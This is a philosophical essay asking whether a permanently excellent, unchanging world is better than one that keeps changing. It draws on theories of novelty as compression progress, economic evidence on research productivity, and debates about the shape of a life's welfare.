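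Chace suspects that a solved world will never arrive, because every problem we have solved so far has revealed several new ones. He prefers the writer Kevin Kelly's "protopia", a world that is very good and gets slightly better every day. But new problems would give people a purpose only if people were still useful in solving them. If machines solved the new problems better too, people in a protopia would still face Bostrom's difficulty of finding a purpose.

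Orwell's complaint and most of James's are about the absence of need or struggle. An unchanging city can still have fires, and its firefighters need as much courage in the tenth century as in the first. James's demand for a new ideal is about change, but only within one person's life, so World S can meet it whenever a young woman there first decides to become a doctor.

Mill's crisis comes closer to an objection to stasis. Even if bakers and firefighters are busy in World S, there is nothing to do for a reformer or for anyone who wants to discover something nobody has known before. World O gives the discoverer a purpose if people still make its discoveries. The reformer also needs improvements that last. If World O kept swinging between 80 and 100, a later generation would undo whatever he had achieved.

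Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's advice to ask about the best trajectory, not the best state. Redundancy alone gives us little reason to take that advice. If being needed is part of welfare, people in a solved world may be worse off than people who still have work to do, and they would be wrong to think they had reached the best state. But they could correct the mistake by switching off some of the machines, and then keep the world unchanged for ever.

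## What counts as novelty and whether it can run out

World O can give a discoverer a purpose only while there is something left to discover. People who defend a changing world want novelty to be more than a difference from everything before, since a machine that prints random numbers could produce that forever. Several writers, most of them computer scientists, have tried to define the kind of novelty people want.

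### Interest as progress in understanding

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats understanding as a kind of compression. Someone who knows the rule behind her observations can record them more briefly, as Newton's law of gravity replaces long records of falling apples with a short formula. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer if she can encode it in few bits, and interesting while her encoding of it is getting shorter:

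I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t.

Here D is the data, O(t) is the observer's state at time t, B is the data's beauty to her and I is its interestingness. When learning goes in steps, the interest of a step is the number of bits it saves:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h),

where h is everything she has observed up to time t+1, p(t) is her method of compression at time t, and C is the number of bits that a method needs to record h. Both methods have to work on the same record, or she would seem to understand less whenever she observed more.

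Suppose a learner studies three recordings, each a million bits long, for an hour. The figures are invented:

| Recording | Bits needed before | Bits needed after | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black screen | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar fugue | 700,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |

The black screen may have interested her briefly, until she realised it never changed. The noise never becomes predictable, but it has no rule for her to find, so studying it saves nothing. Only the fugue has a pattern she doesn't yet know and can learn. Once she has learnt it, the fugue will also score zero, though she will find it just as beautiful.

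So World S's music can stay beautiful for ten centuries, but a fixed repertoire can give each listener only a limited amount of interest. If a listener needs a million bits to encode the whole repertoire at first, then 600,000, then 450,000, and nobody could encode it in fewer than 400,000, her total savings can never exceed 600,000 bits. A child born there starts with the full amount of interest still available.

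*Complex Novelty*, an essay by Yudkowsky (2008), reaches a similar view without the mathematics. Peer's 162,329th table leg is a new object, but he learns nothing from carving it that he didn't learn from the others. Someone working on her first Rubik's Cube learns that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. A second scrambled cube may still be difficult, but she can't learn those things from it again. Yudkowsky calls an insight deep if it makes many later problems easier. Deep insights also score higher on Schmidhuber's measure, because a rule that covers many cases saves many bits.

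Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, apply the same idea to anything that produces a series of items, such as a research laboratory or biological evolution. They call it open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if its products are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error that the observer can expect when she predicts item T after seeing the first t items. Then the two conditions are:

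- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- *Learnability:* whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose a student reads a laboratory's papers in order, and her error in predicting a later paper is T − t, where T is that paper's position and t is the number of papers she has read. After ten papers, her error is 10 for the twentieth paper and 20 for the thirtieth. This meets the novelty condition, because there is always a more surprising paper ahead. After fifteen papers, her error for the twentieth has fallen to 5, which meets the learnability condition, because reading more improves her predictions. White noise fails the novelty condition once she knows that it is noise. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because the channels she has seen don't help her predict the next one.

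All of these definitions depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that keeps designing aircraft. An engineering student could learn from its designs, but a mouse could not understand them and an alien expert would already know the principles.

The two conditions don't specify how much more surprising later papers must be, or how much the student must learn. If her error were 1 + 1/t − 1/T, both conditions would hold forever, but after she had read a hundred papers, all further reading would reduce her error on any later paper by less than 0.01 in total. World O could therefore be open-ended by this definition even if there were almost nothing left to learn.

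### Never repeating is easy

A mind that can store N bits has only 2ᴺ possible states, so if it lives forever and never grows, it must eventually return to a state it has been in before.

The wait for a repeat can be very long, though. Ten new states a second for a billion years come to about 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states. Since 2⁵⁹ is about 5.76 × 10¹⁷, 59 bits are enough to give each state its own pattern, which is fewer than the 64 bits a computer normally uses to store an eight-letter word. A row of 59 lights counting upwards in binary at that rate could run for a billion years without showing the same pattern twice, but hardly anyone would find it interesting enough to watch for an hour.

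Remembering is much more demanding. Schmidhuber estimates that half a human brain's capacity could store about 10⁵ bits a second for a lifetime of 3 × 10⁹ seconds, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits in all. Someone who kept an equally detailed record for a billion years would need about ten million times as much storage. Without it, she would have to forget most of her life or keep only the general lessons.

Forgetting can also end learning. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles until her memory is full. If she has forgotten what a derivative is, she will struggle with an article on the chain rule, however many articles she has read. They conclude that technology can stay open-ended for humans only if we can compress what we know into a form we can collectively remember.

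### Evidence that worthwhile novelty is scarce

Yudkowsky writes that "learning is fun, but it uses up fun". A civilisation can discover evolution by natural selection only once, and if such deep insights are few, its best discoveries may come early. According to Bayesian Investor, Bostrom spends many pages of *Deep Utopia* on whether very long lives and enormous populations would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting. Astral Codex Ten reports that Bostrom is also unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of possible art. Machines could make new works faster than that person could enjoy them, but they might still exhaust the kinds of art worth making.

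Bostrom suggests that whenever people ran out of interesting things, they could slightly change what interests them. This might keep them absorbed, but it doesn't show that there will always be more to find. If Peer came to care about the exact shade of each table leg, every leg would interest him again, but he would still be carving table legs. A change of taste helps more when it reveals a pattern that was already there. For example, Schmidhuber observes that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy Schoenberg more than people who haven't.

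Economists have tried to measure whether discoveries are becoming scarcer. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided the growth that research brings by the number of researchers. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s they needed more than 18 times as many researchers to do so as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Growth continued only because the number of researchers kept rising.

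World O can't keep adding researchers for ten centuries, since its population is no larger than World S's. But its research productivity need not keep halving every 13 years. If ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easy ones, they get harder to find more slowly in a society that finds fewer of them. In a standard economic model with a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so it is half as high after 200 years as after 100.

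The figures also depend on what counts as an idea of constant size. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieved far more in the later period. Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) also question the conclusion in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked patents to American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen and that the connection between patents and growth had stayed fairly stable. They attribute the slowdown to other causes. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can patent a trivial change, but Fort and colleagues also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents.

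Neither study measures learnable novelty directly. A denser chip may be very useful without teaching anyone anything deep, and a proof about prime numbers may teach something deep without being very useful. Still, the studies give reason to doubt that World O would keep making valuable discoveries at a steady rate without increasing effort.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether a learner can tell from past progress how much is left to find. They consider a fixed string of data and a computer that searches for shorter descriptions of it. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments with three simple kinds of computing system supported this result. If World O's scholars had studied the same old manuscripts for centuries without finding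 anything, they would have good reason to expect little more. But some strings have short descriptions that take an enormous amount of computing to find, so a long time without a discovery doesn't prove that nothing is left. Scientists can also get new data by building a better telescope, and then the data are no longer fixed.

### Evidence that it is not

Yudkowsky's main reply to the worry that novelty will run out is that minds can grow. As a person gets smarter, she gets less fun from any given set of problems, because she sees sooner that many of them are alike. But she can also understand problems that were beyond her before. A chimpanzee may stay busy with tasks that would bore us, but it will never discover why some arrangements of a Rubik's Cube are impossible. Each extra bit of storage doubles the number of problems a mind can represent. Far fewer will be worth solving, but even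 if that number grew only with the square of the number of bits, a mind that doubled in size would have four times as many.

Yudkowsky claimed in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which he later marked as obsolete, that the supply of enjoyable problems grows exponentially with intelligence. He admitted he couldn't prove it, but offered our species' experience since we were apes as evidence. That experience is suggestive, but it covers only one increase in intelligence, and the pattern may not hold over a thousand more.

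Minds can't keep growing at a constant percentage rate either. Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* (2009) calculates that a quantity growing by 10 per cent a year would be 10⁴⁷ times as large in less than 1,200 years. He was thinking of pleasure, but the arithmetic also applies to memory. A commenter adds that, according to current physics, the information a sphere can hold grows only with the square of its radius. Memory would therefore have to grow slowly in the long run, though that might be enough if new problems multiplied much faster than memory.

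People can also find something new in old material. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, distinguish the fun of acquiring new information from the fun of reaching it in a new way. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and about two thousand years later Euler found a different proof. New arts can have a similar effect. When the first film directors took up stories that playwrights had told for centuries, they faced new questions, such as where to put the camera and when to cut.

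Mathematics provides the best evidence for an endless supply of novelty. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules, whose rows are called states. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest time a machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before stopping. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians believed but had not proved that the answer for five was 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single program can give the answer for every number of states, because it could also be used to work out which machines ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. Therefore, no method will ever reduce all these problems to routine.

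Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right, since a problem may need a new method and still not be worth anyone's time. One of his commenters couldn't see why solving the nth arbitrary problem in mathematics was any better than carving the nth table leg. The comparison is too harsh on mathematics as a whole, because some problems change how people think about many others, but Turing's theorem doesn't guarantee an endless supply of those. Similarly, Ziesche and Yampolskiy hold that there are infinitely many pieces of information to learn, but concede that they can't prove that infinitely many would be fun for anyone.

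### If the discoveries thin out

In the comparison between the two worlds, how fast worthwhile novelty arrives matters more than whether it ever ends. World O has 10 fewer units of welfare per century than World S. Whether novelty has any final value to offset that loss is still an open question, but suppose it does, and that the discoveries of World O's first century are worth 40 units.

If each century's discoveries are worth half as much as the previous century's, their total value after ten centuries will be just under 80 units, which is less than the 100 units lost. If their value falls more slowly, to 40/2 in the second century, 40/3 in the third and so on, the total will be about 117 units and World O will be ahead. That total would grow without limit if World O lasted for ever. But World O would still fall behind in the thirteenth century, when it would have gained about 127 units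 from discoveries and lost 130.

With the slower decline, its people could do better by changing for a while and then stopping. The discoveries are worth more than 10 units in each of the first three centuries and exactly 10 in the fourth. If the people could then settle at World S's level of 100, their ten centuries would be worth about 1,043 units, compared with 1,017 if they kept changing and 1,000 in World S.

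This assumes that the losses from change stay at 10 units every century. If they are mostly harm from failed experiments, they will shrink as people try fewer new things. If they fell to 10/2 in the second century, 10/3 in the third, and so on, each century's discoveries would still be worth four times the losses, and World O's people would never have a reason to stop.

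## Whether novelty is valuable in itself

World O's discoveries can make up for its lost welfare only if they have value beyond the pleasure and cures already counted in its score of 90. Some people who call novelty valuable may mean that it has final value, so that a history is better, other things being equal, for containing something that never existed before. Others may value only the experience of novelty, such as the surprise of a first hearing or the thrill of working something out. Still others may value novelty only for what it lets people discover, such as a better way to treat pneumonia or bring up children.

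### Whitehead on adventure

The English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead is a well-known defender of novelty. In *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), he lists five qualities of a civilised society: truth, beauty, adventure, art and peace. By adventure he means the search for new kinds of perfection. He claims that "no static maintenance of perfection is possible", and that a society must therefore either advance or decay.

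Whitehead bases this claim on three principles. The first is that everything real is a process, with no unchanging thing underneath. The second is that every achievement is finite. Realising one kind of perfection excludes others, as Berlin said of societies. Even God, he thinks, can realise incompatible ideals only one after another. The third is that a great harmony needs parts that matter individually. The carvings at Chartres, for example, deserve attention in their own right, and they also lead the eye up to the vault and along to the altar.

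These principles don't establish the conclusion. A process can repeat itself, as a heartbeat does. If achievements are finite, the people of World S lack some perfections, but they need not lose the one they have. A cathedral can keep the harmony of its individual parts for ten centuries.

Whitehead's case depends on the psychological claim that repetition gradually dulls appreciation. A civilisation can stay at its height while its people find fresh variations on their ideal, as medieval masons did with Gothic ornament. When the variations run out, people either take up a new ideal or repeat the old one with fading appreciation. Whitehead thought something like this had happened for a thousand years in both the Byzantine and the Chinese empires. China is a poor example, since Chinese inventors developed printing and gunpowder in the centuries after Buddhism arrived.

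New generations also present a difficulty, because a child in World S hears every old song for the first time. Whitehead could reply that she hears the songs as settled classics. He thought Aeschylus and Sophocles were adventurers in their own day, and that students who read them without a sense of adventure miss the point. Some schools do teach old works that way, but a good teacher can make a three-hundred-year-old song exciting.

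Fading appreciation, like boredom, could lower World S's score from 100. But Whitehead adds that people in a stale civilisation may feel no pain and notice no loss. If welfare is simply pleasure, the people of World S might stay at 100 while feeling everything less vividly than people in World O. Whitehead would then have an objection to World S that the scores don't reflect. But he would be objecting to faint feeling, which something other than novelty might fix.

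Whitehead's *Process and Reality* (1929) suggests that he cared most about intense experience, and valued novelty mainly because feeling weakens without it. He describes a world that craves novelty but dreads losing the past and the people it loved. He asks for "order entering upon novelty", in which order never becomes mere repetition and new things always have a settled background. He also writes that both God and the world are in the grip of a "creative advance into novelty", which sounds like a belief in the final value of novelty. In another chapter, however, he calls order and novelty only instruments of God's aim, which is intense experience, and describes God as "indifferent alike to preservation and to novelty".

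### Experiments in living

The case for valuing novelty as a means of discovery goes back to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian educational reformer, and to Mill. Humboldt thought people need both freedom and a variety of situations to develop their powers. A woman with a gift for the violin may never discover it in a village where everyone farms, even if nobody stops her from playing.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people differ in temperament and ability, so no one can work out by reasoning alone which way of life will suit them all. Somebody has to try a way of living before anyone knows what it is worth. If a couple bring up their children in a house shared with four other families, they learn whether it suits them, and their neighbours learn something too, even if the arrangement fails.

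Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026) argues against MacAskill's Saturation View, which treats variety as an end in itself. The paper compares two futures. In one, people lead many different kinds of good life. In the other, a designer has worked out which life scores highest and filled the world with copies of it. The institute expects most people to prefer the varied future and agrees with them, but thinks MacAskill gives the wrong reason. In its view, variety matters because people find out what is worth wanting by living, arguing and changing their minds. Artisans, traders and families each hold part of this knowledge, and much of it exists only in what they do, so no theorist can collect it all and calculate the best future.

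This is a good argument against trusting the designer, but it doesn't fully explain the preference. Suppose people tried every way of life for thousands of years, and the designer then correctly identified the best one. Nothing would remain to be discovered, yet a world of copies still seems worse to many people. The Cosmos Institute could reply that nobody would ever know the search was complete. That is a reason not to build such a world, but we can still imagine that the designer is right and ask whether anything is missing.

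The institute also combines two different claims. It says that variety creates value through discovery, but it also calls variety the condition under which "value itself comes into being". An explorer finds an island that was already there, while a composer who invents a new kind of music gives people something new to value. People could one day finish their experiments in living if these are like exploring, but might never finish if they are like composing. In the second case, each new way of life would be an additional good and not just a piece of information, which would bring the institute closer to the view it criticises.

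In *Against creativity*, Alison Hills and Alexander Bird define creativity in terms of imagination and conclude that it has instrumental value at most, and only in the right circumstances. They think being more creative often conflicts with producing something good. A baker who invents a new loaf every morning will presumably bake a lot of bad bread. But their argument is about creativity as a disposition, so it leaves open whether a good new loaf is any better for being new.

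### Four cases

Moore's test of imagining a thing in isolation can help us choose between the three positions if we apply it to whole histories, because a thing is new only relative to what came before it. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) makes this precise by defining an artefact α as novel in a given situation if α ∉ I, where I is the set of artefacts that its maker already has to draw on. We can therefore compare two universes that are as alike as possible except that one contains something new.

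Here are four cases to test:

- *A new disease.* A village has always suffered from one fever. A virus mutates, and a fever that has never existed before replaces the old one, causing exactly as much pain and as many deaths.
- *An unseen pattern.* On a planet that no creature will ever see, the wind blows sand into a pattern that has never existed before.
- *An erased memory.* A chemist works out the structure of a molecule. She has her memory of it erased, then works it out again with the same delight.
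- *A false discovery.* A machine simulates experiments for a physicist, who derives an elegant new law from the results. She dies believing that it describes nature, but it doesn't.

The table shows what each position implies in its simplest form, taking "new" to mean new to history.

| Case | Novelty has final value | Only the experience counts | Only discovery counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disease | Better than the old one | No better, unless someone enjoys its newness | Better only if it teaches people something |
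| Unseen pattern | Good | Worthless | Worthless |
| Erased memory | The repeat adds no novelty | The repeat is as good as the first time | The repeat adds nothing |
| False discovery | Good, because the idea is new | As good as a true discovery | Worthless, unless the error is instructive |

The disease is the hardest case for the belief that novelty has final value, because hardly anyone would think the village better off for having an original fever. Defenders of that belief might reply that the novelty of a plague is a small good that we overlook because the suffering is so terrible. But the suffering is the same in both universes, so it can't hide a difference between them. *Is diversity good?* (2007) raises a similar difficulty for diversity, arguing that if it were the only or most important good, a society of mostly healthy people would have to promote sickness. That argument doesn't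 refute someone who thinks diversity is one minor good among many, whereas the two fevers are a problem even for someone who gives novelty only a little weight.

Moore discussed a case like the unseen pattern, but about beauty. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had claimed that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asks readers to imagine two worlds that no human being could ever see. One has the finest mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is a heap of filth. He thinks it is better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one. In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, he concedes that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with the enjoyment of beauty.

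We can test whether novelty is valuable in itself by changing Moore's two unseen worlds so that they are equally beautiful, but one has the same sunset every evening and the other never repeats a sunset. Any preference for the second world is probably weaker than Moore's preference for mountains over filth. Whitehead would not accept the example as it stands, because he thought even the simplest events in nature have some rudimentary feeling. For those who don't share his view, the example suggests that novelty is worth very little if nobody notices it.

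The case of the chemist whose memory is erased is a problem for people who value only the experience. If her delight is worth 5 units each time, making the same discovery ten times gives her 50 units, the same total as discovering ten different structures. But the career of different discoveries seems much better, even if the delight is the same and no one else ever benefits from her work. Not everyone will be shocked by the repetitive career, since people happily reread detective novels after forgetting who did it, but few scientists would choose it over a career of different discoveries.

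This doesn't show that novelty has final value, because the chemist with ten structures has also learnt more. There is a further problem if defenders of final value count newness to a mind, and not just newness in history. The structure is new to the chemist's mind as it is after the operation, so doctors could create value simply by making people forget.

Moore's *The Ideal* also bears on the false discovery. It describes someone who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, all of it unreal. The illusion never ends, so it never leads to disappointment. Moore judges this universe greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and the people are real, partly just because the person's beliefs are false. If he is right, the physicist has missed something that her experience can't reveal. A strict hedonist will say that our judgment reflects our ordinary dislike of being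 fooled, which usually has bad consequences. Moore designed his example to exclude those consequences, but they may still influence our reactions to it.

Moore still saw a great good in the illusion, because the person is admiring qualities that really are beautiful. The physicist's law may deserve admiration in the same way. In 1596 Johannes Kepler explained the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres. His theory was new, ingenious and false, but many people are glad that somebody thought of it. Someone who values only discovery can answer that the theory helped start Kepler on the work that led to his true laws, but that is probably not the only reason people like it.

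### Forgetting, and finishing the search

If novelty matters only through experience, people in World S can have it without their world changing. Every twenty years, they could visit a clinic to forget their favourite symphonies, then hear them as if for the first time. Unlike the carp in Schwitzgebel's story, they would have to keep the memories that their friendships depend on, but a careful clinic might manage that. If lives are short, the clinic is unnecessary, because the symphonies are new to each generation of children.

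The pride of being first is harder to supply. A composer in World S can't feel it if she knows that people have sung her song for centuries. The clinic could remove that knowledge, or everyone could agree to lie to her. Someone who values only experience can object to the lie if the composer is likely to discover it and be hurt, but not if she will never learn the truth.

If novelty matters only through discovery, its value ends once people have found everything worth finding. Suppose there are 10,000 truths worth knowing and people in World O discover 1,000 each century. After ten centuries, further novelty would be pointless. The search would last longer if worthwhile problems kept multiplying, as they may in mathematics. But people in World O can never discover a better way to live than the one in World S.

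A world might still gain by learning truths that don't affect welfare, since true belief seemed to matter for its own sake in Moore's example. If so, we need to know whether the value lies in having knowledge or in discovering it. World S can keep a complete library for ever, and its children can learn what is in it, so it would lose only the value of discovering things for the first time.

Humboldt's and Mill's arguments do not avoid this ending, even though each new person has to find out which life suits her. A girl born in the tenth century can't settle that by reading about her great-grandmother. She needs a choice of lives, but those lives need not be new to history. World S could allow plenty of experiments in living by offering the same forty ways of life in every century and letting each young person try several.

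### What makes new things worth having

People who give novelty final value therefore have the strongest reason to want a world that never stops changing, provided they can exclude the new fever. They can do so by holding that newness adds value only to things that are already worth having. Let w be the worth that a thing would have if it were not new, and let n measure how new it is, from 0 to 1. Its value is then

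w(1 + kn) if w is positive, and w otherwise,

where k is the largest proportion that newness can add.

If k is 0.2, an entirely new song that would otherwise be worth 10 units is worth 12. The new fever is exactly as bad as the old one. A worthless page of random digits gets no bonus, however unfamiliar the digits are, and an unseen pattern gets a bonus of at most a fifth of its negligible worth.

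The measure n can't be 1 for everything that never existed before, because Peer would then earn the full bonus for every table leg. It has to depend on how much a thing differs from its predecessors in ways someone could learn from, along the lines that Schmidhuber and Hughes and colleagues suggest, so Peer's 162,329th leg would score almost 0.

A condition for something's value need not be the source of that value. People have to hear a joke to be amused by it, for example, but being audible isn't what makes it funny. So even if newness counts only in things that have worth, it doesn't follow that worth supplies all the value. On this view, newness still makes the new song better than an otherwise equally good old one.

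The bonus would also have to be fairly large. Suppose new arts, knowledge and customs supply 50 of World O's 90 units each century. If these are all entirely new, k must be at least 0.2 to make up the missing 10 units. Nothing in the four cases supports 0.2 rather than 0.02, which would add only one unit.

A better test of whether k is above zero compares two worlds that both score 100 for welfare in every century. At the end of each century, people in both worlds agree to erase their memories and records of music. In the first world, composers then happen to write the same songs again, with all the joy of inventing them. In the second, they write different songs each time. Nobody is deceived, and no generation in either world knows more than any other.

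Many people will still prefer the second world, but this may be because it has ten kinds of music rather than because new kinds appear. Imagine a third world, also scoring 100, in which ten peoples play all ten kinds side by side from the first century to the last and never write another song. Over its whole history it has as much variety as the second world, but nothing new after the beginning. Someone who thinks the third world is just as good as the second values variety, and only someone who thinks it still lacks something gives final value to novelty.

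## Whether improvement is better than constant excellence

Someone who gives novelty no final value can still want a history to get better. They would prefer a World O that improves steadily to one that swings up and down, even if both contain the same total value. Many philosophers agree that the order of good and bad times matters, but they have mostly discussed it within single lives.

### Two lives with the same total

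In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman (1991) imagines two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and rises through early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then falls through a disastrous midlife to a miserable old age. Every moment in one life matches an equally good or bad moment in the other, so the moments add up to the same total in both. Velleman expects most people to think the rising life is better.

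If they are right, premise 2 of the case for a stable optimum is false, because that premise treats the value of a history as the sum of the values of its moments. Velleman adds that if lives were sums, a happy childhood would protect a person against whatever came later, like money in the bank. But readers of a biography don't think its first few chapters limit how well or badly the life can turn out. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because even in a sum, forty wretched years can easily outweigh fifteen happy ones.

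Philosophers who prefer the rising life disagree about why it is better. Michael Slote compares a politician who gains power late and dies in office with one who has the same success when young, then loses power and never regains it. He thinks the first is more fortunate because what happens late in life naturally counts for more. Velleman doubts that timing alone matters. If someone could have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else, he might not care which he got, but he would care if he knew that the early success came before a collapse and the late one after a long ascent.

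Velleman thinks later events change the meaning of earlier ones. An election victory rewards a politician's years of struggle, while a lottery win that made him just as well off would leave that struggle pointless. A couple who work through ten bad years together redeem those years, but someone who divorces and happily remarries may regard them as wasted. This view doesn't make improvement good in itself, but Frances Kamm and Joshua Glasgow think it is, a position Fletcher calls "improvementism" in *All's Well That Ends Well?*. Kamm thinks it is better for a life to improve even if the bad times contribute nothing to the good ones. Fletcher himself thinks a person's well-being at the very end of her life counts for more than her well-being at any other moment.

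### Whether the slope does the work

Sceptics suspect that people who prefer a life that improves are tacitly assuming it contains more welfare. The hedonist philosopher Fred Feldman argues that if a person notices her life improving, she may enjoy that, but the pleasure already counts towards her total welfare. If she doesn't notice, it is hard to see how the upward trend itself could have done her any good.

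Dale Dorsey (2015) tries to treat a life's value as the sum of its moments while still letting their order matter, by allowing a moment's value to depend on events at other times. Winning a sports trophy might be better for an athlete who has trained for years than for a stranger who wins it by accident. In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown objects that this changes the example of two lives with equal totals. If the rising life gains extra momentary welfare from its order, the totals were never equal. If the totals already included that extra welfare, the lives are equally good. Brown also finds it implausible that an athlete who lost all her friends a year later would have been less well off at the moment she received the trophy.

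Hersch and Weltman, in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, explain the preference for a rising life without appealing to hidden welfare. They compare two versions of Benjamin Button, F. Scott Fitzgerald's character who is born old and grows younger. Both versions get 2 units of welfare in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age, but one goes through these stages in the usual order and the other in reverse. At any point before the end, we would rather have the rising life ahead of us, because we want our bad times to be over and our good times still to come. But both lives total 52 units, because the falling life's better start makes up for its worse end.

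That explains why people would choose the rising life for themselves, but not why they might prefer it when comparing the lives of two strangers who died three centuries ago. Hersch and Weltman reply that if a storyteller forgot the order of events, we could still judge fairly well how good the life had been. This is true, but we might revise that judgement if we learned that a marriage had started happily and ended in hatred. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) distinguishes the claim that relations between times affect a life's value from the further claim that those relations form a story. Premise 2 is false if the first claim is true, even if a rising slope has no value of its own.

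### Rising wages and two dinners

Economists have tested whether people prefer sequences that improve. Suppose a worker can earn $30,000 this year and $20,000 next year, or the same amounts in the opposite order. If she takes the larger sum first and saves $10,000 at 10 per cent interest, she can spend $20,000 this year and $31,000 next year. The falling wage is therefore better for her even if she wants to spend more later. But Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, found in a survey that many people preferred rising wages. The preference was weaker when the money did not come from wages, which suggests that people value a pay rise partly as a sign of how well they are doing at work.

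George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (1993) asked 95 undergraduates about free dinners, and 86 per cent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of that group, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when offered both dinners a month apart, 57 per cent chose to have the Greek one first. In a group of about 80 people, 57 per cent is too close to half to show much. The change is more striking, since the share who wanted the French dinner sooner fell from 80 to 43 per cent.

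In four later studies, Duffy and Smith (*Preference for increasing wages*, 2013) found that people preferred rising pay more strongly when the payments were larger. But people who preferred rising pay were no more likely than others to prefer improving sequences of things other than money, which is evidence against a general taste for improvement.

None of these studies keeps welfare equal, as Velleman's example does. A student who has the French dinner first may find the Greek one disappointing, and a student who has the French dinner last can look forward to it for longer. The dinner experiment also did not compare improvement with constant excellence, and students would presumably have preferred two French dinners to either order.

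### The price of the climb

Suppose a society's welfare rises by 10 units a century, from 10 in the first century to 100 in the tenth. Its total is 550, the same as if it had fallen from 100 to 10 or stayed at 55 throughout. Velleman's intuition applies to comparisons like these, where the totals are equal and even a tiny value for improvement would break the tie. But a society that stays at 100 has a total of 1,000. To make up the difference, improvement would have to be worth 450 units, nearly as much as all the welfare in the rising history.

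Two of the explanations can't provide any of those 450 units. If later centuries count for more, as Slote suggests for later parts of a life, the constant society is still better, because it is better off in each of the first nine centuries and equally well off in the tenth. If the end counts most, the rising society gains no advantage, because both societies end at 100.

Glasgow's improvementism gives the rising society extra value, but not enough to match constant excellence. Hersch and Weltman quote his suggestion that the value of a sequence's shape is always less than the difference between its first and last moments. For a rise from 10 to 100, that is less than 90 units. The rising society falls 90 units short in its first century alone, so it can't catch up. The same is true of any rise towards the highest attainable level, because the shortfall in the first period is always at least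 as large as the whole rise. If World O climbed from 81 to 99, its improvement would be worth less than 18 units, but it would need 100 to catch up. A society could avoid this result by climbing for ever, but only if there were no highest level to begin at.

Velleman would reject this arithmetic. He thinks nobody can calculate a life's value from its amounts of welfare, and that there may be no amount of happiness at other times that makes up for some events in a life. But his examples are disasters and wasted efforts, and a constantly excellent life need not include either. He would need a further argument that a life with no misfortunes to redeem is seriously defective.

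### Starting lower on purpose

If improvement were worth more than Glasgow allows, it could give people a reason to make the beginning worse. Suppose each unit by which welfare rises between the first century and the last is worth 2 extra units:

| History | Welfare | Rise | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in every century | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Steady climb from 10 to 100 | 550 | 90 | 730 |
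| 10 in the first century, then 100 | 910 | 90 | 1,090 |
| 0 in the first century, then 100 | 900 | 100 | 1,100 |

The steady climb is still worse than constant excellence, and would be better only if the bonus were above 5 units. But one terrible century followed by nine perfect ones is better than constant excellence, and making the first century worse improves that history further. Starting lower has this effect whenever the bonus is above 1 unit. If the bonus is smaller, no rising history can be better than one that stays at the maximum.

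This kind of bonus gives no reason to delay perfection once the first century is over, because a fast rise from 10 to 100 earns the same bonus as a slow one. A bonus for time spent improving does give a reason to delay. Suppose every century that is better than the last earns 10 extra units, however small the improvement. A society that could have 100 throughout would do better to start at 91 and add one unit a century, for 955 units of welfare and a bonus of 90. It would do better still to start at 99.1 and add a tenth of a unit each time. Its people would give up welfare to earn a large bonus for changes they could hardly notice.

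Glasgow avoids these results by keeping the bonus small, but then, as Hersch and Weltman complain, the total determines nearly all of a life's value. They imagine a genie who offers to replace five years of suffering in your past with five years of happiness. If you are happy now, it would be strange to refuse in order to keep your life's upward slope.

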